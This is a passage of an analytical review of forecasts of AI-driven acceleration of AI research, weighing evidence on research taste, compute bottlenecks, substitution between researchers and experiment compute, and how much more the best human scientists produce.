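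The developers replied that the model also limits taste, so in practice taste grows more slowly than an exponential. They considered the exponential a good approximation around the human range and cited their survey of 12 people. Its answers implied that the value of a standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top was 1.01 times its value between the median and the top if respondents had a field of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 times if they had a field of 100 in mind. The developers advised treating this result with great caution.

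Even a perfect survey of this kind would not measure what researchers 9 SD above the median would achieve. The best of 1,000 researchers is about 3 SD above the median, so the survey covers the first third of that distance.

The reader also doubted that a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste, since the few best people set the direction. The developers agreed that another way of combining individual researchers' taste would be better. Another commenter argued that people acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out and that it goes out of date as a field moves on, so it isn't a general capacity. If so, an AI's taste depends on how many relevant experiments it has learned from, as well as on its effective compute.

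The model and Davidson's example use different units but treat superhuman ability similarly, since each SD is worth a factor of about 1.5 in both, at every level. But in Davidson's forecast, an error about how well copies work together can change the estimated value of ability. It doesn't in the model, because taste is a separate variable.

Separation also lets someone who doubts the rule change it only where the data run out. Suppose we keep 3.7 for the best human in a thousand and vary the value of each SD beyond that:

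| Value of each further SD | Taste at 9 SD, compared with the median researcher |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 11 |
| 1.53 times (the model's value) | 45 |
| 2 times | 220 |

All three rows fit the human data equally well. The predicted improvement in taste also depends on the choice of scale. With the model's value, Greenblatt's six tenfold gains would improve taste about 21-fold on the standard-deviation scale, but only about 3.5-fold if each gain improved an AI's rank 20-fold.

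A fairly small change would reverse the model's median result. With Lifland's December values, an AI's research taste improves by about 0.41 standard deviations (SD) with each doubling of effective compute. At that rate, taste alone would keep progress accelerating if each SD beyond the human range multiplied the value of taste by more than 1.71, rather than the model's 1.53.

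## The case that greater ability will run into limits on experiments

In the AI Futures Model, doubling researchers' taste always doubles the pace of research, even if the company gets no more computing power. Sceptics doubt that ability alone can speed up research that much. Testing an idea for training a better model still uses chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of large trials a year, whether its researchers are ordinary people, a million copies of an AI or one AI far more capable than any human.

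In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls limits on experiments one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. Distinguishing better researchers from more researchers doesn't answer this objection. Tadepalli, who makes that distinction, leaves the objection aside. His model covers when AI thinking can replace human thinking, but not whether a shortage of experiments would stop the feedback loop anyway.

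### When thinking can replace computing power

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Here it is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a lack of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

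The growth law from the first section assumes that σ is exactly 1. A more general formula for research input R allows any value:

R = (γ · C^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

C is the compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of compute. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. Compute then stays fixed while labour grows:

| Increase in labour | Research input, σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0 |
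|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 1 million times | 250,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 1 |

With σ at 0.7, research input can never rise more than 5.04-fold, however much labour the company adds. The same limit applies if we count a more able AI as many ordinary researchers working in parallel, so an AI equivalent to a trillion ordinary researchers would achieve less than 1% more than one equivalent to a million.

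The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight on compute. If σ is 0.7, the ceiling is 2.6 when γ is two thirds and 13 when it is one third. A reader of Davidson's note imagined a world with as much compute as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal person. If forecasters there assumed equal weights, they would conclude that no workforce could make progress more than about five times as fast as Bob. That is absurd, because Bob's world has plenty of compute and very little labour. Forecasters in our world need to know which input is scarce now, as well as how well one replaces the other.

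### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ means for the feedback loop once AI can do all the research. In the notation used so far, with λ for the parallel penalty, β for the depletion of ideas and α for the weight of thinking, progress accelerates under these conditions:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for acceleration |
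|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is larger than β |
| σ equal to 1 | λα is larger than β |
| σ below 1 | β is below zero |

When σ is below 1, research input levels off at its ceiling. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

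They estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. A company with a σ of 2 will buy four times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute will double relative to its wage bill. If σ is 0.5, it will buy only 1.4 times as much, and its relative spending on compute will fall by 29%.

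Whether thinking can substitute for compute depends on how compute is measured. When Whitfill and Wu count raw calculations, they estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which would make thinking a close substitute for compute. When they count experiments close in size to the company's largest models, they get −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

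Companies' spending supports opposite conclusions about whether staff can replace compute, depending on whether compute is measured in raw calculations or large experiments. Raw calculations became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so many more of them that compute took a growing share of their budgets, as it would if compute could easily replace staff. But the largest models grew faster than calculations got cheaper, so the cost of a large experiment rose faster than wages. By this measure, companies spent a growing share on compute as it became more expensive relative to staff, which suggests they couldn't easily use staff instead.

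In an earlier version of their work, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the estimate based on large experiments if they had to pick one. If raw calculations were the right unit, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the result. But the data for large experiments are especially poor. Their only figure for research compute came from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although the estimate is supposed to show how companies adjusted that number. They warn that it could be badly wrong. Both estimates also rest on only 27 observations from four companies, so neither deserves much confidence.

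### Counting compute in r

Whitfill and Epoch AI's Anson Ho roughly estimated r using OpenAI data from 2022 to 2025. Their calculation includes growth in compute, which headcounts don't measure. Each year, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. The equivalent continuous growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1.

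Ho and Whitfill also need to estimate the weight of compute relative to labor in research. They assume that a company in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Adjusting for staff equity and for employees who don't do research, among other things, raises the share to about 75%. They use the average of the two figures, 67%.

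growth in research input = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

r when compute and labour both grow = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

r when only labour grows = 0.33 × 0.96 ≈ 0.32

The last step cuts r by about two thirds, because labour contributes only a third of the input and the rest stays fixed. The same cut would lower the estimate for computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.5. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1, so progress would slow after full automation.

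Forethought reduced r by only about a quarter to account for the same problem, which gave a central estimate of 1.2. A reduction of two thirds would have given about 0.5. For smarter researchers to bring r back up to 1, each doubling of training efficiency would have to be worth nearly four doublings of the number of copies, but Forethought estimates that it is worth two.

The 67% weight on compute may be too high. A reader of Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18, even though the company spends more on chips. Companies may spend more on chips because they need them for their products or to prepare for automated research, and because they can absorb new staff only so fast. With the reader's guesses, the weight on compute would be about 29%, and the same calculation would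 give an r of 0.8.

Davidson raised a different objection. Better software lets a company train a given model with less compute, so it should increase the number of experiments the company can run as well as the number of researchers. If both inputs double whenever software doubles, it doesn't matter whether they are substitutes or complements, and progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. Whitfill agreed and said this had changed his view.

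Davidson's point reverses less than half of the reduction in Ho and Whitfill's r, bringing it to 0.58 rather than back to 0.96. If better software reduces the compute an experiment needs after automation, it also did so before. Past researchers then had experiment compute that effectively grew at 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4 a year, so the first line of the calculation comes to 1.89 instead of 1.15, and dividing 1.1 by 1.89 gives 0.58. The point may not raise r at all if the important experiments have to be run at the scale of the company's largest models and those keep growing, although Davidson notes that a company could stop enlarging them for a while.

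Ho and Whitfill don't take their result as proof that the loop would die out. They think the growth law may fail here because economists designed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Under this law, infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments would still take time to run. They also ask whether making researchers twice as smart is as good as having twice as many, and say almost no data exist on this. Accounting for intelligence could raise r if greater intelligence speeds up research a lot. It could lower r if forecasters also measured progress by how smart AI systems become, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

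### How to test the limit

Ho and Whitfill want experiments instead of more statistical analysis of old data. They suggest giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. If those with small budgets do nearly as well, a fixed stock of chips is less of an obstacle. They also propose checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, a company could rely on small tests.

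Another set of experiments would separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, as Patel and Han have since done with small models. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if data explained most of the progress, though they note that AI systems could also improve data by filtering it or writing new training problems.

These tests are limited in practice because only a few companies can afford to check whether an improvement works at the largest scale. One reader doubted the whole approach and preferred to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of training data.

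None of the proposals varies researchers' ability. A company could do so by testing its strongest and its average researchers on both large and small compute budgets. If the small budget slowed the strongest researchers less, ability would be at least a partial substitute for experiments. The result would still apply only to the range of ability tested.

### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast.

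| Researcher | Usual time for the progress | Time with abundant AI labour | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
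| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

Forethought summarises the range of answers as 2 to 20 times. The scenario multiplies research labour by 900, so even the most optimistic answer implies that most of the extra labour would be wasted. Most of the researchers cited the time needed to run experiments as the main obstacle, and one said that experiments were already queuing for chips.

The scenario also assumed that compute would keep growing at its recent rate. With no new chips, the answers would presumably have been lower. But the AI copies were no more skilled than the people they replaced, so nobody estimated what smarter researchers would do. The sample also leaned towards optimism, because the interviewers found the researchers through their own contacts and think these researchers best represent people who expect fairly fast progress.

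The researchers' comments about choosing experiments are more informative about ability than their overall estimates. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, in which case an AI that could pick them out would achieve much more with the same chips. They disagreed just as widely about practical gains. Estimates of the benefit of never having bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold. One researcher thought that setting better priorities for people and chips could speed up a project 10 to 100 times, and another thought it hardly mattered.

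For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast research would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 60% of the current pace, and individual answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected that safety research needs less compute than work at leading AI companies, and guessed that the companies' work would go at 40% of its current pace.

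That lower guess agrees with Ho and Whitfill's weight for compute. With a weight of two thirds and Forethought's parallel penalty of 0.6, cutting compute to a tenth would slow research to 10^(−0.6 × 0.67), or about 40%, of its current pace. The safety researchers' answer implies a weight of only about 37%. They also expected ten times as much compute to speed them up by 18%, much less than they expected to lose from a tenfold cut. This pattern would arise if compute and labor were complements, because extra chips do little for a team that has no time to use them. But guesses from six people aren't enough to show that the pattern is real.

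### One slow step can hold up the rest

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that we should assume research labour and experiment compute are complements unless we have good evidence otherwise. One well-known estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at about 0.7. They calculate that a value this low in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also observe that AI has improved unusually fast for a software field and that its experiment compute has grown unusually fast too, each by about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but accept that it can't show whether thought could replace them.

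Factories are a weak guide to research, and Erdil and Barnett concede that all this evidence is of low quality. They also pointed out that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically speeding research up. This argument is weaker now than in early 2025, because the AI Futures Project has since inferred a larger speedup from AI than its own model had predicted.

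Erdil and Barnett expect AI progress to continue even when chips run short. They think AI would then speed up progress mainly by doing ordinary work across the economy, including in the industries that make chips and supply the chipmakers. The acceleration would come from more hardware, and would require work far beyond a company's own research department.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues more generally in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a single bottleneck is enough to prevent sustained acceleration. If we can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Anyone who predicts sustained acceleration therefore has to show that researchers could overcome every bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several possible bottlenecks besides experiment compute, including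 training compute and research tasks that still need people.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the slow tenth has to stay in the process. A better researcher might find a method that doesn't need the slow step. For example, a new algorithm can make a long calculation unnecessary, whereas speeding up the other steps would leave that calculation taking just as long. Thorstad would reply that we have no reason to expect such a way around every obstacle.

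Thorstad also argues that AI researchers wouldn't escape the depletion of ideas, which he calls "a feature of problems, not agents". He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first no matter who is fishing. But one of Davidson's readers suggested that a mind that has absorbed the whole internet may find different ideas easy. Depletion also doesn't prevent acceleration as long as r stays above 1.

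The philosopher David Chalmers pointed to the gap between Alan Turing and an average person to show that a little more ability can produce a far better machine. Thorstad's most telling argument is his reply that one observation from the earliest days of computing can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. The same criticism applies to Davidson, who estimates the value of ability from differences between people and assumes it stays the same far beyond the human range. It also applies to estimates of σ from four companies over a decade. Thorstad can accept that it applies to those estimates too, because he thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion.

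That burden depends on how much they predict. Thorstad is discussing machines that exceed the cleverest human in intelligence by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He accepts that diminishing returns may do little to stop research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. Forethought's median forecast, about three years of progress in one year, lies somewhere between these two cases.

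Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept more of the optimists' case, calling AI transformative and expecting its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They are concerned mostly with bottlenecks outside AI companies. For example, an AI might discover drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They think the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's own abilities will. This could be true even if r were well above 1.

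On AI research itself, Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. If the gap persists, full automation will come later than tests on checkable tasks suggest. But Kapoor and colleagues tested particular agents, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve. The tests also don't measure how much a system already better than the best human researchers could learn from a fixed number of experiments.

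### Could better researchers need fewer experiments?

A shortage of compute makes good judgement more valuable. If better researchers can learn as much from experiments half the size, the company can run twice as many, as if it had doubled its chips. If compute has a weight of two thirds and σ is 1, this raises research input as much as quadrupling the staff. If σ is zero, extra staff would not help, but halving the compute needed for each result would still double research input.

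Whether the ceiling on experiments limits superhuman researchers therefore depends on how the formula treats ability. The ceiling applies if greater ability counts as more labour, as in Davidson's conversion. But greater ability raises the ceiling if it increases what a company learns from each experiment, as taste does in the AI Futures Model.

Some historical evidence supports the second possibility. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that researchers first developed the Transformer and the mixture-of-experts design in experiments that a single modern chip could run in about an hour. Those experiments used roughly a ten-millionth of the compute now used to train a leading model. But large advances are probably the easiest to notice in small experiments, and the improvements that companies now keep secret may be harder to predict from experiments of that size. One of Forethought's interviewees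 gave the example of training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2, so a researcher who tested it only on GPT-2 could have discarded it.

Whitfill and Wu's estimates can't settle whether a lack of experiments would limit superhuman researchers, because they treat all research labour as the same. A reader objected that smarter or faster researchers might replace compute even if additional ones can't, and that spending data wouldn't show this because companies can't buy much extra intelligence or speed. Whitfill agreed that the analysis leaves out such differences. An elasticity measured on human staff may therefore not apply to superhuman AI.

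But this reply, like the forecasts, goes beyond the human data, because it assumes that researchers far better than any human would keep finding ways to learn more from the same chips. In the survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland, better taste gave a company of top researchers a 3.25-fold advantage. They guess that the limits of intelligence would allow a further factor of at least 1,000. The interviewee who thought noise limits the choice of experiments would expect much less. Tests of how efficiently AI systems choose experiments are only beginning to provide evidence from outside the human range.

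The more research is forecast to accelerate, the further AI researchers would have to exceed the best humans at learning from experiments. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited labour raises research input about fivefold. If the researchers also learned 3.25 times as much from each unit of compute, which is the survey's estimate of the best human researchers' advantage over the median, research input would rise about 16-fold. A hundredfold rise would require them to learn 20 times as much, about six times that advantage.

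## How much more the best human researchers produce

The disagreement between the four views depends on three factual questions: how fast returns to ability rise near the top of the human range, whether many weaker attempts can replace a stronger one, and whether AI systems that already exceed humans at parts of research keep gaining. Records of scientists' publications and discoveries, and the opinions of people who work alongside the best AI researchers, are mainly evidence about the first.

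### Eight answers from AI companies

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research at their company would go if everyone there were as good as its best person, rather than its median person. Eight people answered, and the median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4.

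Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the figure of 2.5 for raising a real company's staff to the level of its best themselves, rather than getting it from respondents. They assumed that an actual staff is halfway between the two imaginary ones. Speedups multiply, so halfway to a 6.25-fold speedup is its square root, 2.5.

The median answer for better research taste alone was 3.25, which leaves a factor of roughly 1.9 for engineering and everything else.

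Eight friends of the forecasters are a weak sample. Even a larger sample would not show how output rises between the median researcher and the best, because the question compares only those two points. The answers fit both a curve that climbs steadily and one that stays nearly flat until the last few people. The later survey of 12 people for the AI Futures Model also asked about the 90th percentile, and its answers implied that a standard deviation (SD) near the top is worth about as much as one lower down.

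Hiring can also make ability look more lopsided within a company than it is across the profession. Judging from salaries, Kokotajlo and Lifland think the median employee is much closer to the worst than to the best, and they suspect a hiring cutoff is the reason. If a company rejects everyone below a certain level, its best employees will be further above the median than its worst are below it, even if ability across the profession follows a normal distribution.

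### Ordinary jobs and scientific papers

Forethought relies on studies of human productivity for its higher estimate of what smarter models are worth. In that estimate, each doubling of training efficiency is worth 2.5 doublings of the number of copies, so one AI researcher after such a doubling is worth 2^2.5, or about 5.7, of the earlier ones. Output is a natural measure because a person who does the work of two colleagues is by definition worth two colleagues.

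In most jobs, people don't differ nearly that much. In 1990, the psychologists John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch found that one standard deviation of output was 19% of the average in simple jobs and 48% in the most complex ones. Even in the most complex jobs, someone who produced 5.7 times the average would be almost 10 standard deviations above it.

Output is far more unequal in scientific publishing than in ordinary jobs. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of several thousand chemists in an index of abstracts and the contributions of physicists in a history of their field. The number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², so about a quarter as many authors had two papers as had one. Under this law, 61% of authors publish once and one in nine publishes at least six times. A 5.7-fold difference, which almost never occurs in ordinary jobs, therefore separates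 a typical author from one at about the 89th percentile.

Forethought's figure of 2.5 is reasonable if papers are a fair measure of a researcher's value, but far too high if research resembles other complex work. Which is true depends largely on why scientists' output varies so widely.

In 1957, the physicist William Shockley found that the logarithm of scientists' publication rates at several large laboratories followed a bell curve, as happens when many factors multiply. He explained this by listing eight requirements for publishing, including thinking of a good problem, being able to work on it, recognising a result worth having, knowing when to stop, and writing it up well. Someone who is 50% better at each of the eight would publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8).

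Modest differences in skill can therefore produce enormous differences in output, as they can on problems that need several insights at once. The returns to skill may also end in the same way, because a researcher who already recognises every worthwhile result can't get better at recognising them.

Counting papers gives a trivial paper the same weight as a great one, so later studies looked at citations. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues followed the careers of nearly 3,000 physicists in a 2016 paper and found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. They could explain the pattern by multiplying luck, which varied from paper to paper, by a personal factor that stayed nearly constant through a career. Scientists who publish more have more chances at a hit, but two people who each publish half as much would together have the same number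 of chances. Adding more people with a low personal factor, however, doesn't raise that factor. Only part of the inequality among scientists therefore reflects ability that might be hard to replace with more people.

### Salaries, funding and chips

Pay seems to directly measure what companies think a better researcher is worth. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), star researchers at the leading AI companies earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher in AI.

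The economist Sherwin Rosen showed that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and buyers can't make up for lower quality by buying more. For example, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a little over 1% of his time, but few people remember who came second. Both conditions hold in AI. A single improvement to a model can reach nearly a billion users, and a company short of chips can't make up for weaker researchers by hiring more of them, because more people don't let it run more experiments. Top researchers may also earn more because they manage teams or know the results of costly experiments that a competitor hasn't run.

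Epoch AI argues that the cause of the pay gap matters for an intelligence explosion. If a hundredfold gap in pay reflected a hundredfold gap in ability, copying a top researcher would speed up progress much more than copying an average one. But if Rosen's effect explains most of the pay gap, the gap in ability could be quite small.

Even if the best researchers are only slightly more productive than very good ones, hiring more very good ones might not make up the difference. Suppose a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A top researcher learns something from three of them, while a very good researcher learns something from two. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they all learn from the same two experiments. The top researcher is only 1.5 times as productive, but no number of very good researchers can match that output. A pay gap doesn't measure how much more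 productive the best researchers are or how many others it would take to replace them, which are separate quantities.

Pay exaggerates differences in ability in a superstar market, but it can also understate them when it lags behind output. Shockley found that a scientist in the laboratories of his day had to produce 30% to 50% more to earn 10% more. Estimates that infer researchers' ability from their earnings, such as Ekerdt and Wu's, could therefore be wrong in either direction.

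The Matthew effect, which the sociologist Robert Merton named in 1968, distorts counts of papers and citations because credit goes to those who already have it. Funding also goes to those who already have it. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared young Dutch scientists whose grant applications scored just above or just below the line for funding. Reviewers had scored the two groups almost equally, but over the next eight years those just above the line received more than twice as much research funding.

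Computing power is the scarce resource in an AI company, and managers presumably give more of it to people with a record of success. Suppose a leading researcher has four times as many chips as an equally able colleague. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on compute, that alone would make the leading researcher look about 2.5 times as productive. If everyone at the company were as good as its best person, they couldn't all have the best person's share of chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland meant their question to hold the company's compute fixed, but respondents who judged their colleagues by results may not have allowed for differences in their access to chips.

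The spread of good ideas has the opposite effect. A median researcher who follows a star's advice gets more done than they would in a company of only median researchers, so the observed difference between stars and median researchers understates the real one. Nobody has measured either effect inside an AI company.

### When a star scientist dies

Sudden deaths let economists see what a field loses when a leading scientist dies, with less risk that the field was already declining. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the deaths of 112 eminent life scientists. The scientists' coauthors had 5% to 8% less quality-adjusted output after the deaths, and the decline lasted. The stars had apparently been supplying something their coauthors couldn't easily get elsewhere, but the average coauthor still kept more than 90% of their output.

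Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers 452 life scientists, the increase from these outsiders averaged 8.6%. The outsiders drew on different literature, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive.

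Some of a star's apparent importance therefore comes from holding a position that someone else could fill. But the newcomers may have needed the star's earlier discoveries, so their success doesn't mean someone else could have replaced the star from the beginning. We also can't tell from a change in the number of papers, even good ones, whether the field as a whole advanced faster or slower after the star's death.

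A company that staffed its research department with copies of one excellent AI wouldn't have to worry about deference to an eminent rival. But that one AI would have more influence over the direction of research than any star scientist has had, and there would be no outsiders who read different literature. Kokotajlo and Lifland roughly halved one of their estimates to account for this kind of lost diversity. The surge of good work after a star scientist's death supports some reduction, but it doesn't show how large the reduction should be.

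### A few great minds or many ordinary ones

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of "astoundingly mediocre" men. On this view, science divides its problems so finely that ordinary people can solve the pieces, and the great discoveries rest on their results. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the idea in 1972 by looking at whose work physicists cited. They found that physicists overwhelmingly cited a small group of productive scientists at leading departments. The Coles suggested that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists.

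Michael and Barbara MacRoberts objected in 1987 that papers don't cite most of the work that influenced them, especially routine work that everybody uses. Later data favour the Coles on a narrower point. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues found in 2010 that the most-cited papers cite other highly cited papers more heavily than moderately cited papers do. But the Matthew effect could produce the same pattern if scientists prefer to cite well-known names.

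Even if the Coles were entirely right, their result would mean only that adding more average physicists achieves little. Citations to an existing elite can't show how much physics would gain if every physicist were as good as the best.

Simultaneous discovery is better evidence of whether someone else could have taken a researcher's place. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1961 Merton described 264 such cases, including 179 discoveries made independently by two scientists, 51 by three and 17 by four.

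These numbers don't show that every discovery had a second discoverer waiting. The historian Derek de Solla Price observed in 1963 that chance alone produces a similar pattern. Suppose the discoveries within reach at some time attract finders at random, with an average of μ finders each. The share with exactly n finders is:

e^(−μ) · μ^n / n!

Pairs should then outnumber triples by a factor of 3/μ. Merton counted 179 pairs and 51 triples, which gives a μ of about 0.85. At that value, 43% of the available discoveries are never made, 36% are made by one person, and 21% are made by two or more. Only a little over a third of the discoveries that are made would therefore have a second discoverer. Merton thought the true share was much higher, because scientists who learn that someone else has published first often abandon their own work and leave no trace of it.

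Merton saw no conflict between simultaneous discovery and genius. He thought other scientists would also have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them to do so. Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, and these involved 30 other scientists in total. Some, such as Helmholtz and Rayleigh, were great physicists themselves, while others were merely talented. Merton called the genius the functional equivalent of a considerable number of other scientists, which is nearly the same as the idea of parallel equivalents that Davidson described half a century later.

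In Davidson's example, each SD of ability is equivalent to tripling the number of researchers, so matching 30 scientists takes about 3.1 SD, or the best of a thousand people. Kelvin was surely rarer than that, so Merton's count suggests that each SD is equivalent to less than a tripling. But the count leaves out whatever Kelvin alone could have discovered. Merton also identified the 30 scientists with hindsight. A company trying to replace Kelvin in advance would have had to hire many more, because it couldn't have known who would find what.

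A researcher's value also depends on how much sooner they make a discovery than someone else would have. If a rival would have made the same discovery two years later, the first discoverer saved the field two years. An intelligence explosion depends on the pace of research, so a researcher can be very valuable even if others would eventually have made the same discoveries.

Kasparov's 1999 game against the World Team is the closest thing to a direct contest between an exceptional person and an organised crowd. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old whose analysis guided many of the team's votes, was rated more than 400 points below Kasparov. Under the rating formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. A team led by players of this strength still held him to a difficult, nearly balanced game for most of its 62 moves, so thousands of people working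 together made up for much of a very large difference in individual skill.

The team played only one game, so we can't tell how often it would have drawn or won. Team members also used chess programs, and everyone had a day to think about each move, which helps slower thinkers most. Chess also suits a crowd unusually well. Anyone can check a suggested move by playing out the replies on a board, so a good idea from an unknown player has a fair chance of being adopted. Checking an idea for training a large model can take weeks and a great many chips, so a crowd of researchers would have no such easy way to find its best suggestion.

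### Does the gap widen towards the top?

The best researcher leads the tenth best by more papers or citations than the tenth best leads the hundredth. This is true of almost any skewed distribution, so it doesn't by itself mean that returns to ability rise. A forecaster needs to know whether each additional standard deviation of ability multiplies output by more than the last, which depends on the exact shape of the distribution.

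Suppose that ability follows a bell curve among 1,000 researchers and that abler people always produce more. Three shapes that look similar in a small sample give very different answers:

| Shape of the distribution of output | From 100th best to 10th best | From 10th best to best | From best to someone 9 SD above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka's law | 10 times | 10 times | 9 quadrillion times |
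| Lognormal, with each SD worth 1.53 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 12 times |
| Exponential | 2 times | 1.5 times | 6 times |

Moving from the 10th best researcher to the best covers 0.76 SD, compared with 1.04 SD for the step before it. Under Lotka's law, both steps multiply output tenfold, so each SD multiplies output by more near the top. Under a lognormal distribution, which the AI Futures Model assumes within the human range, each SD multiplies output by the same factor. Under an exponential distribution, that factor falls from about 1.9 in the earlier step to 1.7 in the last.

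Lotka's law can't hold indefinitely, as the last column shows, and Price had noticed that the most prolific authors publish less than it predicts. In 2017, Harry Joo, Herman Aguinis and Kyle Bradley compared the candidate distributions across 229 samples of individual output from many occupations. In 75% of the samples, the best fit was an exponential distribution or one whose tail eventually thins out in the same way. The samples measure accumulated output, which also reflects funding and reputation, so this is only indirect evidence about ability. But it doesn't support the idea that returns usually rise towards the top.

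Davidson guesses that the step from tenth best to best might be worth as much as the step from median to best. That would require output to follow something close to Lotka's law. The step from tenth best to best would then be a 6.25-fold gain, compared with 1.4 or 1.5 times under the other two shapes. AI research may be unusual, but evidence from other fields and the survey of 12 suggests that a constant value for each SD is a more reasonable estimate, and a slowly falling value is about as likely.

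Kokotajlo and Lifland think the trend in research taste among humans continues well beyond today's best researchers. They say the median researcher at a leading AI company probably has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and perhaps ten times, while an average person couldn't do the work at all. They see no sign of a limit across that range, so they think it unlikely that the limit is just beyond the best person alive. They compare this reasoning to guessing how long something will last from how long it has already lasted, and suggest that the best achievable human researcher could be about as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary colleagues. They add that human minds are a tiny part of all possible minds, but they compare any estimate of what lies beyond the human range to wading into the sea and guessing its depth miles from shore.

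Their argument gives good reason to expect some improvement beyond the best human researchers, perhaps by as much again as the gap between the median researcher and the best. It is more about how much ability could increase than how much that would speed up research. Forethought considers a much larger improvement. It estimates that a millionfold increase in effective compute, or about six years of progress at recent rates, would put AI researchers above the best human by 2.7 times the gap between the median and the best.

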